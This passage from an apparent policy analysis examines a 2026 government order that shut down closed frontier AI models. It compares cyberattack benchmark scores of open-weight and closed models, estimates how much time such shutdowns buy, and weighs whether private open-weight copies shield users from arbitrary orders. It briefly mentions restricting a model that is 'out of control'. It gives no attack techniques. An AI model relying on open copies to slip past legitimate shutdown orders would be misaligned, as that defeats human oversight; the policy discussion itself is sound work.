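| Mantell and Stewart, October, combined scores | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December, three new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The gap looks larger when scores are compared on the same day. In *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall in the joint British and American tests, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. Both measures can be right, because the difference in scores shows how much more an attacker could do with the best closed model today, and the gap in months suggests how long that advantage will last.

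Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, so it could have lengthened the gap between closed and open-weight models. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind the trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview. Instead, K3.1 Pro matched the newer Mythos 5 within seven months of Mythos Preview's announcement. The tests differ, and neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range, but a large jump by a closed company evidently doesn't guarantee a long lead.

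### How much time does a shutdown buy?

Suppose a government switches off a closed model for good, and nobody else has anything comparable. The shutdown keeps the model's abilities from attackers until an open-weight model catches up:

time bought = gap between the models − age of the closed model when the order arrives

When comparable open weights appear four to seven months after a closed model's release, an order shutting down a three-month-old model delays access to its capabilities by one to four months. The June order came three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights by 5 November, so a permanent shutdown might have delayed access by almost five months, but the actual restrictions lasted 18 days.

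Even five months would have been an overestimate for many attackers, because other closed models were available. Krikorian notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview completed it in three. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. An attacker who could get what they needed from GPT-5.5 lost very little when the government switched off Anthropic's models.

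A shutdown might also lengthen the gap by stopping rivals from distilling the closed model, though they could distill others instead.

What defenders do in the meantime matters more. An order that cuts off everybody wastes what AISI calls preparation time, because defenders lose their best tool while open-weight developers keep working. According to Krikorian, more than 80 security leaders made a similar complaint about the June order. The partial reopening on 26 June was better designed because it let approved organisations, but not the public, use Mythos 5. A government that wants to benefit from a closed model's lead should restrict access this way from the start, unless the model itself is out of control.

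### Did users move to GLM-5.2?

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order, and Graylin and Rosenwasser describe other developers taking advantage of the moment. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as having no risk of export controls. These announcements don't show how many customers changed supplier.

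The closest figure comes from the marketplace OpenRouter. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. But most of that rise must have happened before June, and the two percentages measure slightly different things. OpenRouter's customers also find it unusually easy to switch models.

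Price explains much of the longer trend. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attack simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A customer who moved to GLM-5.2 in June may have been trying to save money rather than reacting to the order.

Separating the two causes would require daily figures for the weeks before 12 June, the 18 days of restrictions and the weeks after 1 July. A sudden rise in GLM-5.2's use that lasted after Fable 5 returned would be good evidence that the order drove customers away. No such comparison seems to exist. The June order is also a poor test because the public had used Fable 5 for only three days and could go back to Anthropic's older models.

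A longer shutdown later in the year would probably have caused more switching. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and K3 could do many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Epoch AI puts open models' lag in general ability at only four months on average since January 2026. A company that lost its usual model for several months would have had a realistic replacement that it could keep on its own computers.

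### Can open copies protect users from arbitrary orders?

Some users want a copy of the weights because a government can't switch it off, and the June order gave them a good argument for having one. Krikorian complains that the government published no threshold that the models had passed and no technical finding, and arranged no independent review. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's similar criticism that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

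A hospital that depends on a hosted model can lose access in an evening because of a dispute it has no part in. If it runs its own copy of an open-weight model, it can keep using it, and the developer can't change or retire that copy. Alexander goes further and argues that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be its user's property.

But someone who uses K3 through a host gets little of this protection, because the government can send an order to the host. Full protection requires the weights and the hardware to run them, which a large bank can afford more easily than a small clinic. A private copy also protects any owner, whether a hospital or a criminal, from every order, including a justified one.

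Krikorian would limit the power to shut models down by requiring a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide some of these safeguards for hosted models through its covered-incident test and right to go to court. But the company would have to obey the order while its challenge was pending, so a careful hospital would still have reason to keep a backup model on its own machines.
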